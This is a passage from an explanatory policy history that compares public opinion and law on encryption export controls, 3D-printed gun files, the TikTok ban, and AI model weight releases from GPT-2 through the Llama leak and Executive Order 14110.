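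Daniel Bernstein had already challenged the licensing system. As a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, he invented an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials told him he needed a licence for his academic paper, his source code and his instructions in plain English. He sued, and a district court ruled for him, first against the State Department's rules and then against the Commerce Department's.

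In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one that the export licensing rules for encryption source code violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The majority reasoned that source code is expression because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. Requiring a licence before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. A licensing system can survive only if it limits officials' discretion and gives applicants a prompt decision and access to a court. The encryption rules let officials refuse any application they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Officials could also refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and the applicant could not appeal to a judge.

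The government asked for a rehearing before a larger panel, and the appeals court granted it and withdrew the opinion in Bernstein's favor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government changed its rules before the rehearing took place, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the district court.

### Counting foreign products

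In June 1999, a month after the Bernstein ruling, researchers at George Washington University and a security company updated the Trusted Information Systems list. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used methods the researchers classed as strong, meaning those with keys longer than the 56-bit standard. They judged foreign and American products to be comparable in quality on average.

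The researchers had looked for products by posting a call for information to mailing lists, reading trade magazines and searching the web, so some of the increase may reflect more thorough searching. Mexico's total, for instance, rose from one to six after they discovered a single company with five products. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition of companies and advocacy groups that wanted looser controls, paid part of the study's cost and had an interest in the result.

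Opponents of the controls used the count to argue that the rules were giving a market to foreign companies. Lance Hoffman, the count's lead author, testified at a U.S. Senate hearing that year. The researchers described foreign companies that warned customers on their websites that American encryption meant red tape and weak keys. They also quoted a government advisory panel's description of Brokat, a German firm that had won half of the European market for internet banking software by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers.

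The Brokat case is better evidence than the total of 805 products. The total shows what a determined buyer could find, and the 1996 committee had already explained why that may matter little if most people use the default. The Brokat case showed that ordinary customers of large banks were getting strong encryption from a foreign supplier, and that an American company was losing the sale.

### The liberalisation of January 2000

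The administration announced a new policy in September 1999. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January 2000, let companies export encryption of any key length to individuals, businesses and other non-government buyers, usually after one technical review. Companies could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Exports to seven states that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained illegal.

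The rule was most lenient toward freely published source code. A programmer only had to email the bureau a copy of the code or its web address before posting it for anyone in the world to download. The bureau said that such a posting would not count as knowingly exporting to a forbidden country, accepting that publishers cannot control who downloads their files.

Later changes fully returned published encryption software to the ordinary export rule on published information. In 2011 the government stopped controlling exports of mass-market encryption programs that people could download in ready-to-run form. The Bureau of Industry and Security's current guidance, *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, places public encryption source code outside the regulations once its publisher has sent the required email. A company that builds a new product from such code still has to check whether the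 product needs a licence. The exclusion later mattered for AI because the January 2025 rule on model weights did not cover published weights, and the 2026 proposals for export controls on open weights raised the same question about published material.

### Why the controls ended

The wide spread of encryption during the 1990s is, on its own, a weak explanation for the lifting of export controls. PGP was available worldwide for more than eight years before the controls fell, and in 1996 the president explicitly declared that foreign products were no reason to lift them. There was a bigger change in who needed encryption. In 1991 the typical user was a privacy enthusiast, and by 1999 banks, shops and hospitals wanted it for ordinary business over the internet.

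That demand gave the software industry a reason to lobby. American information technology companies made about half of their sales abroad, so each lost contract was expensive. In 1999 committees in both houses of Congress approved bills to loosen the controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, neither bill went further, but the administration announced its own policy while they were pending. The government had already made exceptions for banks, then medical users and online merchants, before it opened the market to all non-government customers. Officials relaxed the rules in roughly the order large customers asked, which fits commercial pressure better than any other explanation.

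Court rulings explain a narrower part of the change. Bernstein won in May 1999, four months before the government announced the new policy, and the policy's generous terms for source code closely addressed his complaint. But the ruling covered source code, not the finished programs that companies sold. Other judges had sided with the government, including one who dismissed Karn's case in 1996. Officials could have satisfied the Ninth Circuit by lifting the controls on academics' code alone.

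Intelligence agencies may also have found that they could do without the controls. The January 2000 rule still let the government review most new products before sale, one of the two aims the 1996 committee had identified. It also still required licences for many sales to foreign governments, whose messages interested the NSA most. On the day of the September 1999 announcement, the White House proposed $80 million for an FBI centre to help investigators deal with encrypted evidence. Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a large programme to weaken or get around commercial encryption. They show what the agency did after it lost the argument over Clipper, but they don't prove that its leaders gave up export controls in 1999 because they already had a better alternative.

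Commercial pressure, strengthened by the internet's growth, probably did the most to end the export controls. Public opinion appears to have had little direct effect. Most Americans polled had opposed Clipper, but the people who testified and drafted bills about exports were mainly officials, executives and specialists.

### Apple and the FBI in 2016

Americans' support for private communication did not always extend to encryption. Within a week of the 11 September 2001 attacks, a report circulated that a majority wanted anti-encryption laws. The journalist who had passed it on then published a correction from the pollster in *Clarification and exact wording of encryption poll question* (McCullagh, 2001), because the summary he had quoted left out the full question.

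A clearer test came in February 2016, when a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone it could not open. The phone had been used by one of two attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the previous December. The order required Apple to write software that would let investigators guess the passcode without the phone erasing its data. Apple refused, arguing that such a tool would endanger every other iPhone.

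In a Pew Research Center survey of about 1,000 adults that month, 51% said Apple should unlock the phone to help the investigation, while 38% said it should not, to protect its other users. By then, millions of Americans carried phones with strong encryption.

These answers do not show that support for privacy had fallen since the Time/CNN poll, because respondents in 1994 weighed privacy against wiretaps in general, while those in 2016 considered a dead killer's phone. Wording also mattered in 2016. A Reuters/Ipsos poll taken within days of Pew's asked whether people agreed with Apple's decision to oppose the court order, and 46% did while 35% did not. Together, the two polls suggest that many people wanted secure phones and also wanted the police to get into the killer's.

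iPhone owners were only slightly more protective of the product. In Pew's survey, 47% of them thought Apple should unlock the phone and 43% thought it should not. The sample included only a few hundred owners, so that gap is within the margin of error.

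## 3D-printed guns and TikTok, 2013 to 2026

The State Department's Munitions List, which had covered encryption software, also covers guns and the technical data for making them. In 2013 the department used it against the computer files for a plastic pistol, but copies spread. TikTok was different because one company ran the service and could switch it off, but about 170 million Americans were using it by the time Congress acted.

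### The Liberator and its copies

A 3D printer builds a solid object in thin layers from a digital design. In December 2012 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, began posting designs for gun parts, and in early May 2013 it released the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. The group had to host the files itself because MakerBot had removed gun files from its popular design-sharing site, Thingiverse, after the school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut (AIwire, 2013).

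On 8 May 2013 the State Department asked the group to take the files down. Officials reasoned that foreigners can download anything on the open internet, so posting a gun design counts as exporting it and needs a licence. Wilson complied but said that removing the data from public access "might be an impossible standard", as Smithsonian magazine reported. People had already downloaded the pistol's files more than 100,000 times in two days, according to NHPR's *After 100,000+ Downloads, Group With 3-D Gun Plans Goes Dark* (2013).

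The Congressional Research Service's *3D-Printed Guns* (2018) also explains that export law covers only transfers to foreigners, so officials could not use the order to stop Wilson from giving the files to Americans by other means. Federal law let Americans make an unmarked gun for their own use. The government was using a rule about foreign access, but most people who disliked printed guns were presumably worried about crime at home.

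Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing, as Daniel Bernstein had in the encryption case, that the government could not require a licence before publication. A district court refused to suspend the rule while the case went on. The Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld that refusal in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016) because the public interest in national security outweighed the harm to the group. It did not decide the free speech question. The majority knew that the 2013 files were still on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, and treated this as a reason for caution, since any new files would stay online permanently even if the government later won. Critics of controls usually cite such copies as evidence that a rule is pointless.

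### The 2018 settlement and the polls

The Trump administration reversed the government's position in 2018. It settled on 29 June and agreed to let anyone distribute the files online, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. Defense Distributed planned to post them on 1 August, but states sued, and Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked publication on 31 July. Trump wrote on Twitter that selling plastic guns to the public "doesn't seem to make much sense!" In November 2019 Lasnik ruled that the government had acted unlawfully because it had not justified its change of position.

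Large majorities of Americans opposed putting the blueprints online. Axios' *Exclusive poll ... Rare consensus across parties* (2018) reported an August survey of 2,096 adults in which eight in ten said the blueprints should not be available online. Axios put the share among gun owners at 76%, while SurveyMonkey, which ran the poll, put it at 73%. The Hill's *79 percent say posting online blueprints for 3D printed guns should be illegal* reported agreement from 86% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans. Morning Consult's *Voters Oppose Digitized 3D Gun Blueprints, Support Laws for Self-Made Firearms* put opposition lower, at 64%. Gun owners were less united when YouGov asked about printing guns instead of posting designs, with 52% opposed and 29% in favor.

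Reason's *60% of Americans Say Government Should Prohibit People from Printing 3D Guns* reported 60% support for a prohibition in December 2013. The 2018 polls found more opposition, but this doesn't show that opposition grew as the files spread, because the 2013 poll asked about printing guns and most of the 2018 polls asked about posting blueprints. A person could accept a hobbyist printing a pistol and still object to sharing the design with everyone. Together, the polls show only that a majority opposed printed guns from the start, when very few people had a printer.

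The files eventually left the Munitions List. The Ninth Circuit overturned a later order by Lasnik in April 2021, and his injunction ended on 26 May (Federal Register, 2021). The Commerce Department took over regulating the files, and its rules still require a licence to post printer-ready gun files online, as the 1996 rules did for encryption software.

### Visible harm and the laws of 2022 to 2026

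After 2018, federal regulators turned to the kits of nearly finished parts that companies sold and buyers completed at home. Many untraceable guns came from these kits. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) required sellers of kits that buyers can readily turn into a working gun to hold a licence, run background checks, keep records and put serial numbers on their products, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The rule did not cover the files used to print guns. Manufacturers and owners challenged the rule, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the Gun Control Act of 1968 covers at least some kits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Kits that take special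 tools or expertise to assemble may still fall outside the Act.

By then the harm was easier to see. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) reports that police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, though the federal count did not separate printed guns from guns built from kits. Some of the increase may also reflect police looking harder. In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, in Manhattan, and police think he probably used a 3D-printed gun.

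Critics can only describe a technology's risks until it hurts someone, after which they can cite police records and name a victim. In 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave more to a hunger charity after reading about one girl in Mali than after reading statistics about millions. A replication published in 2023 found little sign of this effect, so it is uncertain how much naming a single victim influences people.

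Gun polls are better evidence that harm changes opinion, though the change can be brief. The share of Americans who told Gallup that guns were the country's top problem rose from 1% in January 2018 to 13% in April, after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February. By July it was back to 2%, according to Gun Owners of America's *Facts on 3D Printed Guns*. Support for stricter gun sales laws held up better, at 61% in October, though NRA-ILA's *Americans Oppose Gun Bans* (2018) noted that this was below its peak after the shooting. Both groups oppose gun control and had reason to stress the decline, but the numbers are Gallup's.

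Laws outlast that kind of attention. Florida raised its minimum age for buying guns within weeks of Parkland, and the law remained after most people had stopped naming guns as the top problem. Something similar may have happened with printed guns. A majority already opposed them in 2013, and later harm gave legislators a reason to act on an opinion that many voters had held for years without thinking about it much.

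About a third of states had restricted homemade, unmarked guns by mid-2026, and three went further that year:

- Colorado made it a crime in May to print a gun or a gun component. A first offence is a misdemeanour and a second is a felony.
- New York's law, also signed in May, covers the files and the machines. *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* describes new crimes of unlawfully possessing, selling or distributing blueprints. Printers sold in the state will eventually need software that refuses to print guns, but not before 2029.
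- California passed a similar printer requirement in September, but it depends on whether ASTM International, a standards body, publishes a suitable standard. If ASTM hasn't done so by July 2029, the state may stop checking.

Lindsay Gilchrist, one of the Colorado bill's sponsors, argued for it partly by saying that 3D printing had become "much more accessible" (EIN Presswire, *CO Dems’ Bill to Prohibit 3D Printing of Ghost Guns*). In 1996 the White House had cited the spread of encryption as a reason to loosen controls, but encryption had large business users, whereas few people had a lawful need for a printed gun and the harm fell on strangers.

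Printer owners are a larger group. The number of 3D printers in the world grew from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than three million, and nearly all of them make toys, tools and spare parts. Critics of the printer laws worry about schools, small businesses and hobbyists. The legislature weakened the California bill considerably. *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) reports that earlier versions included a state list of approved printers and fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The head of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both laws, told the Associated Press that the blocking technology is "not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere.

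### TikTok, a service already in mass use

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business. Fortune (2020) reported that 50% of Americans opposed the order and 41% supported it, with support at 79% among Republicans. The order had no effect before he left office. The share of American adults who use TikTok kept growing, from 21% in 2021 to 37% in *TikTok use grows as ban support falls* (2026).

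In four surveys between 2023 and 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults, "Would you support or oppose the U.S. government banning TikTok?" *American Trends Panel Wave 164 February/March 2025 Internet Topline* (2025) gives the full series, and Pew's reports on each survey break down support by TikTok use and party. Figures below are percentages, and each party includes independents who lean towards it.

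| Survey | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Support, users | Support, non-users | Support, Republicans | Support, Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50 | 22 | 28 | 19 | 60 | 60 | 43 |
| September–October 2023 | 38 | 27 | 35 | 16 | 47 | 50 | 29 |
| July–August 2024 | 32 | 28 | 39 | 10 | 42 | 42 | 24 |
| February–March 2025 | 34 | 32 | 33 | 12 | 45 | 39 | 30 |

TikTok users opposed a ban much more than non-users did in every survey. Age alone does not explain the gap. YouGov (2024) found that 50% of users under 30 and 51% of users aged 65 or over opposed a ban.

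Growth in the share of adults who use TikTok explains only a small part of the fall in support. If that share is *u*, overall support on the March 2023 figures is 19 × *u* + 60 × (1 − *u*). Setting this equal to 50 gives *u* = 24%, and the same calculation for 2025 gives 33%. If users and non-users had each kept their 2023 views, the extra users would have lowered support from 50% to about 46%. The other 12 points came from people in both groups changing their minds, mostly non-users, whose support dropped by 15 points.

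TikTok's spread may still have influenced non-users indirectly, since someone whose children and friends use the app every day without obvious harm may come to see it as less dangerous. Pew found that the share of adults who saw TikTok as a threat to national security fell from 59% in May 2023 to 49% in early 2025. Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (2025) reports that 83% of supporters of a ban named data security as a major reason and 75% named Chinese ownership. Among opponents, 74% named free speech and 61% named insufficient evidence of a threat. Unlike 3D-printed guns, TikTok had no police count or named victim as evidence of harm.

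### Other reasons support for a ban may have fallen

Republicans may have followed Trump when he changed sides on TikTok, but he did so too late to explain most of the fall in support for a ban. He had tried to force a sale in 2020, but he opposed a ban in March 2024 and presented himself as TikTok's rescuer the following January. Support had already fallen by 12 of the eventual 16 points before autumn 2023, and in those months it fell more among Democrats than among Republicans.

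Trump's influence fits the later figures better. From autumn 2023 to early 2025, Republican support fell by 11 points, while Democratic support ended one point higher. Even so, many Republicans did not follow him. In YouGov's poll, taken days after he came out against a ban, 66% of Republicans backed the proposed law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owners sold it. In a large survey before the November election, nearly 70% of Republicans did (Soler and Schaffner, 2025, *A lot of Democrats might agree with Trump about TikTok*).

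The first Pew survey may also have overstated support. Pew interviewed people while TikTok's chief executive was testifying before a hostile committee of Congress. Pew Research Center's *By more than two-to-one, Americans support U.S. government banning TikTok* (2023) explains that respondents had already answered a quiz question about where TikTok's owner is based, then 14 questions on foreign policy. Both could have made them think of China. The 2025 question came from a survey about the internet. If the later surveys had fewer such questions beforehand, part of the 12-point drop between March and autumn 2023 may have come from the questionnaire or the week's news.

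In an experiment reported in *National security versus freedom of speech*, Tran, Diep and Booth (2025) had 498 people who did not use TikTok read media coverage that presented the ban as a question of either security or free speech. People who saw TikTok as a threat were more likely to support a ban, but only among those who read the security version. Concern about free speech lowered support in both groups. Non-users' fears about TikTok may therefore have had less effect on their support for a ban once security had faded from the news.

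### Missouri and the wording of the ban

Saint Louis University's *Missouri Voters Side with Hawley* (2025) reports that 46% of 900 likely Missouri voters surveyed by YouGov in February 2025 favoured a TikTok ban, 34% opposed one and 20% were not sure. Pew found 34% support nationally at about the same time. Some difference was to be expected, because Missouri is a Republican state and likely voters tend to be older than other adults.

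Partisanship cannot explain all of it, though, because 62% of Missouri's Republican voters favoured a ban, against 39% of Pew's Republicans. The Missouri question was about "banning access to social media platforms owned by other countries (for example, TikTok)", so it covered foreign-owned platforms in general. Unlike the Missouri survey, Pew counted independents who lean towards the party as Republicans.

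Support was also higher when pollsters mentioned a sale. YouGov found 49% in favour of the "sell or be banned" law in March 2024, and Soler and Schaffner report 54% in the pre-election survey, which seems to have offered no "not sure" option. Congress had passed a sale-or-ban law, so Pew's question about a plain ban probably understates support for the government's policy.

### How the TikTok law ended

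President Biden signed the law in April 2024. From 19 January 2025, it barred app stores from offering TikTok and web hosts from serving it unless ByteDance cut its stake in the American business to below 20%. It did not punish users. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law that January, and TikTok shut itself down in the United States for about 12 hours. The app came back after Trump, who was about to take office, promised not to prosecute the companies that served it (Chander, 2026, *How to Make Sense of Trump's TikTok Deal*).

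Trump then postponed enforcement every few months for a year, and on 22 January 2026 TikTok announced a new American joint venture. According to CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban*, ByteDance kept 19.9%, and the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX together took 45%. ByteDance leases its recommendation algorithm to the venture, and Oracle checks the code. In 2024 the Justice Department had told a court that Oracle could not check it well enough to remove the danger. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) reported that by July 2026 government lawyers had concluded that a separate ban on TikTok on official devices no longer applied to the new company.

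TikTok's users got to keep the app, but others also wanted it to survive. Soler and Schaffner point out that Jeffrey Yass, one of Trump's top donors, was a major investor in TikTok. The law failed even though it could be enforced; the shutdown had taken effect within hours. By contrast, most people wanted printed-gun designs off the internet, but no company or agency could remove them.

| | Home copying | Encryption | Printed guns | TikTok |
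|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful users | Most American households by 1992, for taping | Few in 1991; banks, shops and hospitals by 1999 | Few | About 170 million Americans in 2024 |
| Visibility of harm | Low; industries disputed the lost sales | Low; the main loss was secret intelligence | High; police recoveries and a named victim | Low; mostly a possible risk |
| Remaining point of control | Recorder makers and Napster's index, but not Kazaa | Companies' products, but not PGP | Kit sellers and perhaps printer makers, but not the files | App stores, web hosts and TikTok itself |
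| What opinion did | Majorities accepted private copying and called limits unfair | Most preferred phone privacy to wiretaps in 1994, but 51% wanted Apple to unlock an attacker's phone in 2016 | Majorities opposed them in 2013 and 2018 | Support for a ban fell from 50% to 34% |
| What the law did | Allowed home taping, put a royalty on digital recorders and stopped Napster | Loosened export controls from 1996 to 2000 | Moved files to looser export rules, then tightened rules on kits and printers | Required a sale, went unenforced for a year and ended in a partial sale |

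## From GPT-2 to the Llama leak, 2019 to 2023

AI researchers in the 2010s usually published the models they trained, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it thought the model was too easy to misuse. Over the next four years developers tried releasing models in stages, through an interface, or only to approved applicants. Meta took the last approach with Llama in 2023, and the weights leaked online. Within months pollsters and the White House were asking who should have access to model weights.

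### GPT-2 in four stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights. It could continue a passage of text coherently for a page or more, though getting a good sample took a few tries and the model sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI published a version less than a tenth the size and kept back the full model, the training data and the training code. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use GPT-2 to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

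OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it might be the wrong decision. It knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped only to keep their number small at first while the field discussed what to do. American officials had similarly defended export controls on encryption as a way to gain time.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, wrote the next day that language researchers had reacted largely negatively to the decision. Some thought the model was nothing special, and some suspected OpenAI of wanting publicity. Others defended the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could not last unless researchers considered how people might misuse what they published.

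In May OpenAI named its method "staged release," which means publishing larger and larger versions of a model so that people can study each one before the next comes out. It also shared the unpublished versions with selected researchers. Some of them, at Cornell University, asked people to rate how credible they found text from the different versions.

| 2019 | Weights in the version published | Credibility out of 10 | What OpenAI said about others' models |
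|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No figure | Some researchers could reproduce GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Many could already train a model as capable as this version |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1,558 million | 6.91 | Others had released larger models since August |

OpenAI justified the May release partly by arguing that it added little risk, since many others could build such a model. Soon after the August release, two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, and their colleagues trained their own copy of the full-size model and published its weights. In *OpenGPT-2*, they pointed out that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to replicate.

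Staged release had some influence on other developers. In its August update, OpenAI reported that Hugging Face and a team in Seattle had adopted similar policies. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released only a small version of its own model because that matched what others had already made public. But this restraint lasted only while everyone able to publish a model cooperated.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write white supremacist or jihadist propaganda, but OpenAI knew of nobody who had done so outside a laboratory. The company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Its detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone. The lack of evidence could mean that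 the model was harmless, that it was too weak to interest criminals, or that nobody noticed the misuse.

The credibility scores were more useful. Going from 355 to 774 million weights raised the score by 0.65, but doubling the size again added only 0.19. OpenAI said this small gain made it more willing to publish the last version, so it did use evidence from the earlier stages.

### GPT-3 behind an interface, Stable Diffusion in the open

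OpenAI did not release the weights of its next model, GPT-3, which it introduced in 2020. The model had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and outsiders could use it only through an API. OpenAI said that selling access would pay for its research, that few organisations could afford to run so large a model themselves, and that it could respond to misuse more easily if it kept the weights. It had not given the first reason when explaining its decisions about GPT-2. From then on, the company's safety argument and its commercial interest both favoured withholding weights, so outsiders could no longer tell how much each mattered.

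Other developers also limited access more often after GPT-2, according to Solaiman's review of the main releases from 2018 to 2022. Language models with fewer than six billion weights tended to stay open, while large companies kept their most powerful ones closed. Most of the exceptions came from groups founded to be open, such as the volunteer collective EleutherAI. Researchers disagreed about who was responsible for misuse. In a survey that Solaiman cites, about half of those working on language thought developers bore an ethical responsibility for what others did with a published system.

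In 2022, OpenAI offered DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on its website to people from a waiting list. Stability AI, a London start-up, built a comparable model called Stable Diffusion and planned to let people try a hosted version before it published the weights. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened. Stability AI officially published them that August, under a licence that prohibited harmful uses.

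Stable Diffusion ran on a good gaming computer, and users could switch off the filter that blocked sexual images. In September Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California, urged White House officials to act against the release of unsafe models like Stable Diffusion, and suggested export controls among other measures. A week later OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL·E 2. It credited better safety systems, but people it refused access could already download a competing model.

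### How Llama got out

Meta tried to share model weights while controlling who received them. On 24 February 2023 it announced Llama, a language model in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. Academics and researchers in government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights, which Meta granted case by case under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. Meta said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it wanted to help researchers without large computing budgets, and that the restrictions would "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

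The restrictions held for a week. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that on 3 March someone posted a torrent of the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who use a torrent download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so Meta had no central copy to remove. The model's four sizes together take up about 236 gigabytes at two bytes a weight. Within another week a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, had published software that ran the smallest size on a laptop.

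A leak was likely however carefully Meta chose recipients. If each recipient had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing on the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 100 recipients (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), 63% with 1,000, and over 99% with 5,000. By July Meta had received more than 100,000 requests.

Meta did not deny the leak. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quoted a spokesperson who said that some people had tried to get around the approval process but that the policy still balanced "responsibility and openness". The company asked websites to remove copies and told GitHub, a code-sharing site, that one user's copy infringed Meta's copyright, although no court had decided whether copyright covers weights. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the model.

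In June two senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They complained that Meta had released Llama with few protections against misuse and asked how it had weighed the risks beforehand.

### Meta's new terms for Llama 2

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released the weights of Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. Anyone could get them after giving contact details and accepting a licence. Meta (2023) argued that openness was safer because thousands of outside developers would test the model and find its faults, and it cited demand for the first Llama as a reason to widen access.

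The new licence mostly limited what people did with the model. It prohibited certain uses and barred licensees from using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model, which ruled out distillation into a rival. According to Fortune (2023), organisations whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023 had to ask Meta for a separate licence. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Hugging Face, thought Meta had studied its competitors and wanted some control over who used the model and for what.

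The leak probably made this change easier, since Meta gave up little secrecy by publishing a successor to a model that anyone could already find. But it was probably not the only reason. Meta had given researchers the weights of an earlier language model, OPT, in 2022, and did not mention the leak when it announced Llama 2. It also had less reason than OpenAI to keep weights secret, because it earned its money from advertising, not from selling access to a model.

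### The July 2023 commitments

Three days after the Llama 2 release, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights by limiting access to staff who needed it and watching for insiders who might steal them. The promise covered only future models more powerful than those already on the market. Because it addressed only theft and accidental release, Meta could sign it and still publish weights deliberately.

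Ipsos polled 1,000 adults about the commitments on 24 July. According to *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts updated until early 2024, respondents read that companies would invest in security to protect weights, "the most important part of an AI system". Of those polled, 72% supported this and 16% opposed it. The question did not say that the promise covered only unreleased weights, or that some companies released theirs publicly. The answers are therefore little evidence of attitudes toward publishing weights, because a person can want a company to protect its weights and still accept its decision to release them.

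People who used AI were more likely to support the security promise. In Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023), 81% of those who had used an AI chat or text program in the past month backed it. They were only 15% of the sample, or about 150 people, so the exact gap is uncertain. They also trusted the companies more (67%, against 48% of all adults), so some may have been endorsing the companies rather than asking for tighter control. Still, 71% of all adults said Congress should turn the commitments into law.

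The companies had said they would keep their voluntary commitments to the White House until regulations on the same subjects came into force, but Congress did not pass any. Nine more companies, including Apple, had signed by July 2024, but no law required any of them to show what they had done. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all 16 companies on what they had made public, and 11 scored zero for securing weights. A company may protect its weights well and publish nothing about it, so these scores are better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security.

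### The first poll on open-sourcing

Six weeks after the Ipsos survey, YouGov asked Americans whether developers should publish their models at all, apparently the first time a pollster had done so. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) commissioned the online poll of 1,118 voters, which ran from 2 to 6 September 2023 and had a margin of error of 3.2 points. AIPI reported in *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* that 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful models, 23% supported it and 30% took neither side.

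AI Impacts quotes the proposal as "we should open source powerful AI models". Respondents read brief arguments, then accepted or rejected it. The question did not mention weights. AIPI explained that open-sourcing an AI model usually means publishing its weights, but that most respondents would probably not know the word "weights", so it had simplified the question "at a slight cost of technical precision".

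Respondents may have understood the question in different ways. Those who knew "open source" from ordinary software could have thought it meant publishing code, and Time's article on a later AIPI poll described open-source AI as the release of "source code". Others may have guessed the meaning from the arguments they had just read. Respondents also had to decide whether "powerful" models included Llama 2 or only some future system. And people who think companies should not publish a model may still not want the government to stop them, so the 47% cannot be read as support for a ban.

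Even so, a 24-point lead is far too large to be sampling error, and it fits other answers in the same survey. AIPI's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reported that 65% thought keeping AI away from bad actors was more important than providing its benefits to everyone, while 22% thought the reverse. The question made people choose between the two aims, which supporters of open models would call a false choice because they expect outside testing to make models safer.

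AIPI said its mission was to demonstrate that the public has valid concerns about AI, and it planned to use polling to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It also said that politicians had an incentive to support slowing AI down. Its founder, Daniel Colson, said that voters were wary of letting powerful models spread to "anyone who can get their hands on them". AIPI chose both the question and the arguments that respondents read. A single poll taken six months after the Llama leak cannot show whether the leak changed anyone's mind. Later polls with different wording about open models allow a better test.

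### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies on AI. The order did not formally define "widely available" weights. It gave only the example of weights posted publicly on the internet, and left open whether a gated download like the first Llama's would count.

The order addressed widely available weights only for what it called dual-use foundation models. To qualify, a model needed broad training data, at least tens of billions of weights and many possible uses. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model still qualified if its developer had added safeguards, since users might remove them. GPT-2, which OpenAI had thought too dangerous to publish in 2019,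 would have been far too small to qualify.

The order did not restrict publication. It recognised that publishing weights could bring substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, and it told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report to the president within 270 days. This led to a federal inquiry in 2024. The order also required developers of the largest models to tell the government who held the weights and how they were protected. Until officials set a better threshold, this generally applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, roughly a hundred times as many as the largest Llama 2. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

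## Governments consider limits on published weights, 2024 to January 2025

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study published weights. One of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), ran the inquiry from February to July 2024. In the same months, California's legislature debated a bill on large AI models, and the European Union's AI Act became law. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the first American export controls on model weights. None of these governments prohibited publication outright. They differed on what developers owe the public after publishing a model and on how to judge a new release when similar models are already online.

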